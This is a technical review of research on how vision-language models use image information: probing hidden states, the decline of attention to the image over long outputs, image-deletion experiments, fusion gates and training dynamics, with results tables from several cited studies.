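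The altered colour left about as strong a trace in failures as in successes. The distance between the hidden states for the blue and yellow bananas was 0.81 to 1.20 times as large in successes as in failures. The confidence of probes a tenth of the way through the network differed by less than 0.03 between the two groups. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the colour but the prior then overrides it, which they call an arbitration failure.

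This is good evidence against the simplest form of blindness, in which no information about the change gets through. It is weaker evidence that the model has the concept "blue" available, because the distance counts every difference between the two images, including any unrelated to naming a colour. The paper acknowledges that probes trained on labels for specific attributes would better test whether the states contain the attribute itself or something correlated with it.

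Another of the paper's arguments is nearly circular. Across seven models, the altered colour's lead at the final layer predicted the success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.847, while the distance between hidden states did not. But the paper counts a case as a success when the altered colour leads at the final layer, so the average lead and the success rate measure nearly the same thing.

### Counting the third leg

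*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* uses a harder task and tests timing more directly. It takes 197 pairs of pictures from the counting tests of Vo and colleagues. Each pair has an original and an edited version, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the originals but only six of the edited pictures. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it got the original right, it gave the same answer for the edited picture.

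The researchers trained the count probes on ordinary photographs that the model had counted correctly. They then applied the probes to edited pictures for which the model gave the familiar count, using only layers where the probes were over 90% accurate on held-out photographs. The probe for at least one intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above one half in 49.8% of these cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

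The probe could read the right count in many of the failures, but not in about half of the smaller model's failures, at least at the last prompt token. Checking several layers also makes the probe more likely to hit the right number by chance, and in the published examples its readings jump around from layer to layer.

The researchers then compared how far each edit moved the probe's reading with how far it moved the model's output. A shift of one standard deviation in the probe's reading came with a change in the output's log-odds of only 0.12 in layers 12–23, but 0.88 in layers 24–35. The weak link in the middle layers is more informative than the strong link at the end, which is unsurprising because the model computes its output from the same state that the last probe reads. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, with the strong link beginning 59% and 77% of the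 way through the network, respectively.

The researchers ran the state-exchange test only on the 3-billion-parameter model. They gave the model the normal picture and replaced the last prompt token's state at one layer with its counterpart from the edited picture. Before about layer 21 of 36, the replacement hardly affected the log-odds of the true count against the familiar one. The effect then rose from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27, almost entirely in that layer's attention step, and reached 0.301 at the last layer.

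The final figure, 0.301, matters more than the jump because it is the average effect of the whole edit. Replacing the state at the last layer reproduces the model's output for the edited picture. Adding a leg raises the odds of the right count over the familiar one by a factor of only about 1.35. The test shows when the evidence reaches the answer position and how little of it gets there, but not that the late layers overrode a strong earlier signal. A swap at an early layer also leaves the normal picture's image tokens in place, and the old count can re-enter from them at layer 27.

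A separate experiment suggests that the visual tokens contain more information than the model normally uses. Fine-tuning only the language model on edited pictures raised its accuracy on such pictures from 11.6% to 65.2%. Copying only the middle layers of the fine-tuned model into the original gave 24.3%, while copying the last 14 to 20 layers gave the largest gain. However, the training and test pictures came from the same collection, so some of the gain may be memorization.

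### Answers that survive blur

The second half of *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* measures how many answers stay the same as the image deteriorates. The researchers blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even outlines were unrecognizable. On average, 32.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers stayed the same at every step, compared with 28.7% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 48.1% for LLaVA. These unchanged answers were about as accurate as the models' answers to sharp images.

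That last result is weaker evidence against the model than it may seem. A surviving answer is one the model also gave for the sharp image, so it should usually be about as accurate as its other sharp-image answers. On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half the answers survived and 93.3% of those were correct, while overall accuracy fell from 92.7% on sharp images to 56.8% on blurred ones. A model that answers accurately on sharp images and answers "no" whenever the image is too blurred to make anything out would produce similar figures, because all its original "no" answers would survive.

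The control conditions show more clearly how much the models used the images. The table gives accuracy over all 42,078 questions.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.6-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 65.0% | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| Greyscale | 61.1% | 63.7% | 51.8% |
| Strongest blur | 37.2% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| No image | 34.8% | 37.8% | 34.2% |

With the strongest blur, the models do about as well as with no image. So nearly all the accuracy the images add depends on detail that the blur removes. The blur results work better as a criticism of benchmarks than as a measure of how often models ignore pictures.

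### Encoders that beat their own models

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares VLMs with their own vision encoders on tasks that need little outside knowledge, so the models have no familiar answer to fall back on. In three of the tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second has four lettered points, and the model must choose the matching one. To score the encoder alone, the researchers picked the lettered point whose patch vector was most similar to that of the marked point.

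The table shows two of the four encoders they tested. DINOv2 learned from images only, and CLIP from images with captions.

| Task | DINOv2 alone | VLM with DINOv2 | CLIP alone | VLM with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point across views or lighting | 81.9% | 17.0% | 53.2% | 18.1% |
| Match the same part on two objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 38.4% | 29.7% |
| Match parts by function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 17.1% |
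| Choose the closer object | 88.7% | 65.3% | 85.2% | 62.3% |
| Match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 76.1% | 53.8% |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8% | 31.5% | 50.3% | 32.8% |

In all four VLMs, using a real image instead of a blank one raised accuracy by at most ten points. Yet the same readout worked almost as well on the visual tokens after the connector and through most of the language model's layers, so the tokens still contained the information. Training a few extra prompt vectors helped little. Fine-tuning the language model usually helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connector with the same number of adjustable parameters.

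The comparison is somewhat unfair to the VLMs. The encoder is scored with a procedure that is given the points' locations and what to compare, while a VLM has to find the points, read their letters and work out that it should compare them. Several of the VLMs' scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four points, which suggests trouble with the answer format or a preference for certain letters. After fine-tuning, the language model attended more to the marked points, so part of its earlier difficulty may have been finding them.

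### Lost or unused?

The strongest evidence that language models fail to use visual detail they have comes from matching points, judging depth and naming the colours of altered objects. Comparing the model's own visual tokens matches points much more accurately than the model's answers do. Judging depth from the encoder's output also works much better, though it requires an extra network trained to estimate distances. Liu et al. (2026) found something similar in *Seeing but Not Believing*. They used attention in a model's deep layers to locate the relevant part of an image, and highlighting that part raised accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models.

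On other tasks, the encoder seems to lose the information. SigLIP, another encoder in the comparison by Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, scored 24.8% on its own when matching parts by function, which is no better than guessing. When the encoder in an InternVL model did poorly on a task, the full model did not make up for it. *SemVink* (2025) describes pictures with a hidden figure that models miss at full size but recognize when the image is shrunk. Shrinking adds no information, so the encoder seems to have trouble representing a large shape made of distracting detail. But shrinking also leaves the language model with fewer tokens to search, so the language model may be partly responsible for the failure.

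Visual information can also reach the language model in a form that leads it to confuse concepts. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) identifies directions in the hidden states that represent visual concepts. Shifting a hidden state along one of these directions can make a model report a red flower as blue, which shows that the model uses them. The more two concepts' directions overlap, the more often models make particular errors. A probe might still separate two concepts that the model mixes up.

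The timing of recognition could also matter. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue in *Too Late to Recall* that answering a factual question about a pictured person or thing takes two steps, first recognizing it and then recalling the fact. According to the summary of the problem in *Process then Retrieve*, recognition can come too late for the early layers that handle recall. The model can then fail to answer even though the encoder has captured the needed visual information and the language model has stored the fact.

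The failure to count legs falls between the two diagnoses. In tests by Vo and colleagues, a classifier could read the count from the encoder's output, but the full model did poorly even on plain rectangles. A classifier trained on many labelled examples can learn to detect a faint difference that the language model never learned to use. If that happened here, it is misleading to say that the model "sees" the fifth leg and chooses to ignore it.

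Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to strengthen the visual evidence by adding the average difference between hidden states for altered and normal pictures to every token in an early layer. In three models, this raised accuracy on altered colours by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points, from starting levels of 84–88%. A more selective version raised it by 2.0 to 3.8 points. Even the best result removed less than a third of the errors, although the researchers had picked the best-performing layer for each model. If the evidence had been present in a usable form and merely too weak, strengthening it should have fixed most errors.

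## Does the image matter less as the answer gets longer?

Answers can range from one word to a caption or chain of reasoning hundreds of tokens long. *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) points out that in an insertion model, each new token adds to the text while the number of visual tokens stays fixed, so the image's total share of attention tends to shrink unless the model focuses increasingly on it. With 256 visual tokens, 50 prompt tokens and equal attention to every token, the image would get 84% of the attention at the start of the answer and 20% after 1,000 tokens.

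That is a prediction about attention, and the image's influence could change differently as the answer gets longer. Researchers also track the log ratio of each token's probability with and without the image. A third method is to delete the visual tokens partway through the answer and measure the loss of accuracy, which tests whether the rest of the answer still depends on direct access to the image.

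### Attention falls early

Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, averaged attention over every layer and head while VLMs reasoned through mathematics problems with figures. Attention to the image peaked early and then dropped, while attention to the model's own text grew until it dominated. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, found the same pattern in eight models on four benchmarks, with the peak in roughly the first few tens of tokens. Even the highest attention to the image from any single head declined.

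Competition from new text can't explain the whole curve, because it would lower attention to the image from the first token. Instead, attention rises before it falls, as *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) also reports. In *Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction*, Goel, Das and Takahashi (2026) trained a version of Gemma 4 31B to copy data points from charts and recorded its attention. Attention to the image fell over the output in all 50 real charts. It still fell in 38 of them when measured as a share of attention to the prompt, which excludes competition from the generated text.

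The late part of an averaged curve comes only from questions with long answers. Sammani and Deligiannis plot a position if at least 20% of answers reach it, so the two ends of a curve can come from quite different sets of questions.

### The effect on each token

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, calculated log ratios for captions of photographs, setting the visual features to zero in the comparison run. In LLaVA-1.5, the average log ratio fell from 0.39 in the first half of the caption to 0.07 in the second. The image therefore made a typical token about 48% more probable in the first half and 7% more probable in the second. In Shikra, another 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 1.13 to 0.41.

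In InstructBLIP, the effect of zeroing the image features was close to zero throughout the answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's query-based connector, whose learned queries dominate the output, so zeroing the features is probably a poor test of whether this design uses the image.

*ReMAP* (2026) describes a similar decline during reasoning. It replayed each chain of reasoning word for word with the image patches shuffled. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities with the original and shuffled images, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.0320 to 0.0039. The divergence measures how much the image affects the probabilities, but not whether it makes the text more or less probable. Removing the images did not always make the text less probable.

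The average can be low even when a few tokens depend heavily on the image. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the image's effect is concentrated in a few steps. If the image made one token in 50, such as the colour of the banana, about 33 times as probable and had no effect on the rest, the average log ratio would be 0.07, the same as in the second half of LLaVA's captions.

The log ratio also leaves out the image's indirect influence through earlier words. In addition, the second half of a caption may contain more general remarks, which need less visual evidence wherever they appear.

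A low log ratio also doesn't reliably identify mistakes. Zhao and colleagues used it to predict which tokens in 50 captions named objects that weren't in the photograph. A random token naming an absent object had a lower log ratio than a random other token about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Deleting the image partway through

To test whether models still need the image, Sammani and colleagues deleted the visual tokens' stored keys and values at a chosen step and let the model continue. Deleting them after about 200 tokens had almost no effect on accuracy. Sammani and Deligiannis repeated the test on eight models. The table shows Qwen3-VL-32B, which had the longest-lasting losses.

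| Image deleted | WeMath | LogicVista | MMStar | HallusionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 74.3% | 51.6% | 62.3% | 75.7% |
| At step 50 | 67.6% | 27.9% | 56.9% | 74.2% |
| At step 100 | 70.3% | 35.5% | 60.8% | 75.5% |
| At step 200 | 73.6% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 75.6% |
| At step 300 | 73.9% | 47.5% | 61.8% | 75.6% |

On LogicVista, a test of logical reasoning about pictures, deleting the image after 50 tokens cut one model's accuracy by nearly half, even though attention to the image is usually past its peak by then. Deleting the image at step 200 lowered the other seven models' scores by less than two percentage points on every benchmark.

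Some of this recovery occurs because answers end before the image is deleted, not because of how models use images. If an answer ends after 150 tokens, deleting the image at step 200 can't change it. Qwen3-VL-4B's answers on HallusionBench averaged 109 tokens, so most of them had probably ended before the later deletions. Scoring only the answers still in progress at each step would give a better estimate of how much they depend on the image.

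This problem affects the HallusionBench result at step 50 less. More than half of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers were still in progress, and accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. HallusionBench questions have yes-or-no answers, and 50 tokens may be enough to describe the relevant part of the figure.

Sammani and Deligiannis also conclude that models can lose most of a video's tokens early in the answer without becoming less accurate. This is true of some models, but deleting tokens at step 50 lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on MVBench, a video benchmark, from 68.0% to 62.5%.

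### What the text already carries

Deleting the visual tokens doesn't delete the information that has already passed from them into other hidden states and into the written words.

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* tests this with scenes of coloured shapes. Qwen2.5-VL-32B first identifies which quarter of the picture contains a unique object, then counts the objects of a given colour in that quarter. The researchers blocked attention to the image during the second answer. Accuracy barely changed if the first answer had listed the colours of the objects in that quarter, but fell if it had listed only their shapes at the same length.

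The same happened with text the model wrote itself while reasoning. Blocking the image just before the model named the first colour it needed reduced the model's accuracy, but blocking it after the model had stated all the necessary colours had no measurable effect. Replacing the stored image with one that had a different correct count shifted the model's answers towards the new count if done before the model had stated the colours, but not if done afterwards.

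The timing therefore depends on what the model has written as well as how much. However, a model's answer may also be fixed by the time it has named the colours, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

Hidden states, as well as the generated words, carry information from the image. In another test, the researchers gave the model the same first 64 tokens of an answer in two conditions. Blocking the image after those tokens lowered accuracy from 87% to 81% when the question tokens had been able to attend to the image, and from 80% to 66% when they had not. The visible text was identical, so the hidden states must have made the difference.

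Attention to the image can therefore fall even when the answer depends entirely on the picture. If the model writes "the banana is green" in its first sentence and repeats the colour at the end, it may not need to attend to the image the second time. A misreading would persist in the same way. If the first sentence says "yellow", the final answer will probably draw on that word, and the image can't correct it if it no longer affects the answer.

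### When every token needs the picture

Some tasks require a model to keep returning to the image instead of reading it once and continuing from its own description. To copy a scatter plot into a table, it has to find a new point for every pair of coordinates. Goel and colleagues used this task because they could check each point against the chart. They measured precision, the share of extracted points that lie close to a real point.

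On real charts, GPT-5.6 Luna's precision fell from 61.4% in the first quarter of its output to 49.1% in the last, and Qwen3.8 Flash's fell from 50.3% to 27.9%. Position in the output may explain the drop, but the models also work through each chart from left to right, and the right side may be harder to read or have fewer annotated points. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of missing annotations, made synthetic charts with complete annotations, and mirrored charts so that the same data appeared at the opposite end of the output. The table gives the change in precision in percentage points.

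| Model | Real charts, first to last quarter | Decline beyond missing annotations | Synthetic charts, first to last quarter | Same data written late instead of early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −12.2 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.2 | −7.9 | −4.9 | −5.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −17.2 | −12.3 | −6.7 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | −22.4 | −14.2 | −8.6 | −23.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | −13.0 | −9.1 | −9.4 | −23.9 |

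The mirrored charts, which had a single data series in this comparison, are the best evidence that accuracy declines over a long output. All five models read the same data less precisely when they wrote it later.

Models also sometimes stopped following the chart and wrote points in evenly spaced grids or copied an earlier series. An automatic detector flagged such patterns in 10% of GPT-5.6 Luna's outputs for real scatter plots and 71% of Qwen3.8 Flash's. On synthetic charts with a deliberately empty region, GPT-5.6 Luna placed a total of nine points in that region under the ordinary prompt and 651 when the prompt stated a minimum number of points.

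Length alone doesn't seem to cause the decline. When Goel and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first 20 to 200 points of a correct answer, the number of points supplied had no detectable effect on the precision of the next 50. The added text competed for attention but was all correct, so the model's own earlier errors may do more harm than the amount of text. Attention to the image also didn't predict individual mistakes, since it was about equal for correct and incorrect points at the same position in the output.

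### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so an early misreading of the image can carry over into more of the text. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. The reasoning models did worse on perception tests and paid less attention to the image. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people where there were four.

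The extra training could have weakened perception in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Liu and colleagues also varied the length within each model by shifting its hidden states towards those typical of long or short reasoning chains. Accuracy rose and then fell as the chains got longer, and it peaked at shorter lengths on perception tests than on mathematics. Shifting hidden states too far in either direction might damage a model, but the researchers report a similar pattern when they controlled length with a token limit or a prompt to continue. Leaving the chain empty also lowered accuracy, even on perception tests.

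One proposed metric is the area under a curve that plots a model's reasoning accuracy against its perception accuracy at different reasoning lengths. On RH-Bench, the 1,000-question benchmark introduced with it, nine reasoning models scored between 0.46 and 0.63.

Sammani and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they asked ordinary VLMs to think step by step. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.6% on mathematics but fell from 71.8% to 69.8% on RealWorldQA, which tests spatial perception. InternVL-3.5-4B's accuracy on RealWorldQA fell from 66.0% to 51.6%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's improved and GPT-5.2's did not change.

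They explain the losses by saying that models lose focus when they write more than they need to. In a direct test of this on RealWorldQA, cutting the reasoning off at 300 tokens instead of 1,024 recovered the loss in Qwen2.5-VL-72B but changed the scores of the other five Qwen models by less than a point. If length harms those five at all, it must do so within the first 300 tokens.

Training and decoding methods can counter the decline in attention to the image. *Remember-R1* (2026), for instance, slows it by using reinforcement learning to reward continued attention.

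### Looking again

When a model writes "let me check the picture again", it adds text but no new visual tokens. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) reports that reasoning models wrote more of these checks when essential visual information was missing, but showed little ability to decline to answer.

Cropping or enlarging the picture with a tool adds new visual tokens near the end of the sequence, and each can cover a smaller part of the scene. Because these tokens come after the question, they can also attend to it, which the original visual tokens can't.

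Goel and colleagues tried a simple version with their fine-tuned model, dividing each chart into 12 tiles and running the model separately on each. It found 67% of the real points, up from 48%, but its overall precision didn't improve. Within the output for the tiles, precision still fell from 42.5% over the first 50 points to 24.0% over points 100 to 199.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models that can choose how to inspect an image. Its 161 questions about scientific images are based on a benchmark by the company Handshake AI. Models can run code and view processed copies of the image. Each model attempts every question three times, and its score is the share it gets right all three times. On November 6, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 64%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 63%. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each answered around three-quarters of the questions correctly at least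 once, but Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 45% because its answers were less consistent.

Models that did more inspection did not reliably score higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. Artificial Analysis also reports that more intelligent models tend to call fewer tools. Inspection could still help, since a model with weaker vision may need more of it to reach the same score. Running the same model with and without the tools would be a better test.

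Artificial Analysis also considers how models without native vision interpret images. A model that can't take in visual tokens can still use code to turn pixels into text, such as positions and brightness values. Its attention to visual tokens would be zero throughout the answer, but the answer could depend on the image.

One task is to find the molecular weight of a faint protein spot, labelled 22, on an image of a gel. The correct range is 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa). GPT-6 Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly in six turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 18 turns. It measured the reference bands, calculated about 53 kDa for the printed label and 48.7 kDa for the spot, and also answered correctly. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and viewed 20 images, but answered 50–70 kDa. It seems to have measured the label and its arrow instead of the spot. If so, measuring the same marks more precisely could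 not have corrected the answer.

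## How does training set the weight given to the image?

How much a VLM relies on its image depends largely on training. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower its loss, a measure of its error in predicting the correct tokens. A few designs include a gate, a learned fusion weight that multiplies the image information before it joins the text. Researchers can read a gate's value after training, but it can be a misleading measure of how much the model uses the image.

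### A gate that closed

Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, studied gates in image-aided translation, where a model translates a photograph's caption and can also use the photograph. Their Gated Fusion model turns the photograph into a single vector and adds it to the vectors for the words:

H = H_text + Λ · image vector

Λ = sigmoid(W · image vector + U · H_text).

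H_text contains one vector for each word in the source sentence, and W and U are learned matrices. The sigmoid function keeps every entry of the gate Λ between 0, which excludes the image, and 1, which includes it fully. Each word has its own entries, so the model could use the photograph for "bat" but not for "the".

The researchers trained the model on 29,000 captions from Multi30k, a dataset with English, German and French versions. The average gate started just above 0.5, was about 0.48 after one pass through the data, and then gradually fell to almost zero. Across three test sets in each target language, it ended between 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ and 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. In a second model, which looks up related photographs for each sentence, it ended no higher than 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹. With gates that small, the photograph has no practical effect on the translation.

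A sigmoid gate with small random weights starts near 0.5 whatever its inputs are, so only the later fall in its value is informative. Wu and colleagues, however, interpret the early values as heavy reliance on the image.

Even so, the gated model translated slightly better than a text-only one. It scored higher on four of the six tests, with an average gain of about 0.3 points in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Replacing the photographs with random numbers gave about the same average gain. A text-only model did as well or better when the researchers tuned its weight decay, which keeps parameters small. They conclude that the image acted as a regularizer, a disturbance during training that makes a model less likely to memorize a small dataset. Gains this small could also be partly due to chance.

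The photographs became useful when the English-to-German test was repeated with incomplete text. Masking common content words hid about 45% of the tokens.

| Model | Extra input | BLEU | Average gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | None | 11.39 | – |
| Gated Fusion | Photographs | 14.79 | 0.047 |
| Gated Fusion | Random numbers | 11.40 | 0.032 |
| Retrieval model | Photographs | 16.67 | 0.011 |
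| Retrieval model | Random numbers | 12.08 | 0.010 |

The same design that had excluded the photographs now gained 3.4 points from them. The gate value also rose, but it differed little between photographs and random numbers. The retrieval model, for example, scored 4.6 points higher with photographs than with random numbers, though its gate value was almost the same for both.

### When a gate's value misleads

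A gate's effect depends on the size of the vector it multiplies. Wu and colleagues warn that in an earlier translation model with a similar gate, the image vector was about ten times smaller than the text vector, so even an open gate added very little image information. Suppose the text vector has length 10. An image vector of length 1 with a gate of 0.9 adds 0.9, or 9% of the text vector's length. An image vector of length 40 with a gate of only 0.1 adds 4, or 40%.

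Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *The Gate Always Closes*, found that a signal can lower accuracy even when its gate is nearly closed. They gave VLMs a signal about how regions of the image relate to one another, in addition to the usual visual tokens, and trained a gate to control the signal's weight. In one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gate ended at 0.005, but accuracy on questions about relations between objects was still lower with the signal on (44.0%) than with it off (50.7%).

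In an earlier version of the design, the vectors carrying the signal were far too long, at about 36 times the length of word vectors. The language model also rescales each token's vector to a standard size at the start of every layer, which undoes much of the shrinking applied by the gate. Most of the signal's effect therefore appears within the first few thousandths of the gate's range.

In a different version, the gate nominally let through 44% of the signal, but accuracy was 53.2% whether the signal was on or off. Attention was also a poor guide in a third version, where the positions holding the signal drew about 40 times as much attention as they would by chance, and 38 times as much when they contained only zeros. Farazi and colleagues recommend testing whether a model uses a signal by removing it, instead of reading the gate or the attention weights.

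The gates ended close to zero in all 15 runs on Qwen2-VL-7B and all three on InternVL3-8B. Those models could still use the image through the ordinary visual tokens, which had no gate. One explanation for the low gate values is that the extra signal depends only on the image. If training rewards the model for scoring a correct caption above a wrong one for the same image, the signal tends to shift both scores by about the same amount, so opening the gate does little to reduce the loss. Under ordinary next-token training, the signal seems to have been mildly harmful.

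### Gates that start shut

To build DeepMind's Flamingo, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) inserted new cross-attention layers into a trained language model and multiplied each new layer's output by a gate, tanh(α), where α is a learned number. Since α starts at zero and tanh(0) is zero, the model initially behaves exactly like the text-only one. Training can then open the gates gradually, so that the new, untrained layers don't disrupt the language model.

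Removing the gates from the 3-billion-parameter version lowered its overall score from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training less stable. When the gates were kept, their values moved away from zero in every layer, so training did give the image some weight. However, Alayrac and colleagues caution against comparing gate values across layers, because the size of the signal before gating may also vary with depth.

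Flamingo's gates opened while those in the translation models closed, probably because Flamingo's training task required more information from the image. A complete English sentence contains nearly everything needed to write its German translation, but the opening words of a photo caption aren't enough to predict the rest.

MOSS-VL still uses gates that start at zero. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* describes them on both the attention step of each cross-attention layer and the feed-forward step that follows. Averaging all these gates would still miss much of the image's influence, because the text-only layers process states that already contain image information.

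A gate can also vary from word to word. Ganescu, Salhan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking to Learn*, trained small models for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition with a limited training budget. At every decoding layer, their model computes

h = g · h_text + (1 − g) · h_cross,

where h_cross is the result of cross-attention to the image and g is between 0 and 1. A low g gives more weight to the image side. The researchers averaged g by part of speech over 1,034 tokens of held-out image descriptions. Nouns, verbs and adjectives got more visual weight than conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation. Numerals and prepositions also leaned towards the image, as one might expect for words like "two" and "on".

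The pattern is sensible, but g correlated only weakly with how concrete a word was (rank correlation −0.14). Because h_cross already mixes text with visual information, 1 − g is not the image's share.

The gate also didn't make the model more accurate. On VQA, the model scored 50.0% with the gate and 50.6% without it. On Winoground, which tests whether a model can match similar captions to the right images, it scored 51.6% with the gate and 51.3% without it. The model without a gate may learn to select visual information in a similar way through cross-attention, or word-by-word selection may not matter much on these tests. Each image was also represented as a single vector, which left little visual detail to select.

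### Models without a single fusion weight

Most current VLMs insert visual tokens into the text sequence and have no gate. Their attention weights change with every token and question, and don't reflect image information that has already passed into the text tokens. Barua and colleagues fitted one weight for each input to models' answers, but these weights summarize behaviour and don't correspond to a parameter in the network.

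In mainstream VLMs, visual tokens are much longer vectors than text tokens, according to *The Unseen Bias* (2025). Each layer adds an update to every token's vector, and an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less. For example, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, but one of length 10 by only about 6 degrees. As a result, visual tokens change more slowly than text tokens as they pass through the network.

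Adding a normalization layer after the connector, so that image and text vectors have similar lengths, improved LLaVA-1.5 on image-and-text benchmarks and on MMLU, a text-only exam. The scale of the connector's output therefore affects how well a model combines its inputs, although it isn't a fusion weight and doesn't determine how much attention the image gets.

### Why training can favour the text

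A VLM usually starts with a language model that can already predict many of the words in its training answers. Training reduces the loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. The derivative of this loss with respect to that token's raw score is p − 1. If the language model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 for a ripe banana, the derivative is −0.10, so the example does little to train the model to use the image. For a green banana, where "green" starts at 0.05, the derivative is −0.95 and the training signal is much stronger, but green bananas may be rare in the training data.

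Questions that give away their answers have the same effect. Asadi and colleagues, for example, trained a text-only model on chest X-ray questions of this kind.

Even when both inputs are informative, the model may learn to use one faster than the other. To study this, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See-Saw Modality Balance*, trained small classifiers on both inputs, on top of frozen image and text encoders, then blanked out one input during testing.

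| Task | Both inputs | Image only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101: identify a dish | 76.0% | 63.5% | 13.0% |
| Hateful Memes: detect hate speech | 65.1% | 55.6% | 64.3% |
| MM-IMDb: identify a film's genres | 44.1% | 18.4% | 18.9% |

The image dominated in the food task, the text dominated in the meme task, and neither dominated in the film task. In the food and meme tasks, the loss also fell faster for a classifier that used only the dominant input.

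Kwon and colleagues explain this with gradients. A gradient points in the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, so training takes a small step of size λ in the opposite direction. For the classifier that both inputs share, the gradient is the sum of an image part g_v and a text part g_t. The effect of the step on the loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ −λ‖g_v + g_t‖² = −λ(‖g_v‖² + ‖g_t‖² + 2 g_v · g_t).

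Suppose the text part has length 3 and the image part has length 1. If they are perpendicular, the last term is zero and the loss falls by 10λ, 9λ of it from the text part. If they point the same way, the loss falls by 16λ. If they point in opposite directions, it falls by only 4λ, less than the 9λ from the text part alone. The full analysis also includes the gradients of the separate image and text layers.

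This describes one training step, so it doesn't prove that the slower input stays behind. But both parts of the network learn from the same error. Once the text has raised the correct answer's probability, p, to 0.90, the factor p − 1 is only −0.10 for the image layers too, even if they have learned little.

The argument does not imply that text must dominate, as the food task shows, but text starts with an advantage in a VLM because the language model is already trained. The experiments used classifiers much simpler than a VLM, although the researchers also tested their remedy on BLIP, a model that generates text.

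That remedy, called BalGrad, adds a loss that brings the image-only and text-only predictions closer together, with a stronger pull on whichever is doing worse. If the gradient of the main task conflicts with this goal, the method removes the conflicting part. On Food-101, accuracy rose from 13.0% to 25.5% with text alone and from 76.0% to 80.3% with both inputs. On Hateful Memes, it rose from 55.6% to 57.6% with the image alone. But on MM-IMDb, which was already balanced, accuracy with both inputs fell by about a point. Better accuracy from the weaker input alone shows that the model learned more from it, but the model may not rely on it more when it has both.

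### Rewarding attention to the image

The training loss can reward attention to the image directly. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, training six VLMs on worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The loss includes a penalty of −log A, where A is the share of attention that a reasoning token gives to the visual tokens, averaged over all layers and heads. The penalty falls from 1.61 when the share is 0.2 to 0.92 when it is 0.4. Another penalty discourages the model from giving the final answer a high probability early in its reasoning.

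Because the method trains attention, an increase in attention can't show that the model uses images better. The researchers therefore also measured visual dependence, which they defined as the log ratio of the correct answer's probability with the real image to its probability with a blank one, averaged over the reasoning steps. The table shows their results averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Attention-guided fine-tuning |
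|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| CLEVR (geometric scenes) | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| CV-Bench (varied visual tasks) | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Attention-guided fine-tuning gave higher visual dependence than ordinary fine-tuning in 17 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Gemma 3 12B on ChartQA, at 0.74 compared with 0.75. Accuracy also improved in all but one combination.

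Ordinary fine-tuning reduced visual dependence on all three benchmarks, and the new method mostly made up for that loss. Compared with the original models, visual dependence under the new method was higher in seven combinations, the same in two and lower in nine. A lower value doesn't always mean the model makes little use of the image, because the blank-image run keeps the reasoning text, which may already state what the picture shows.

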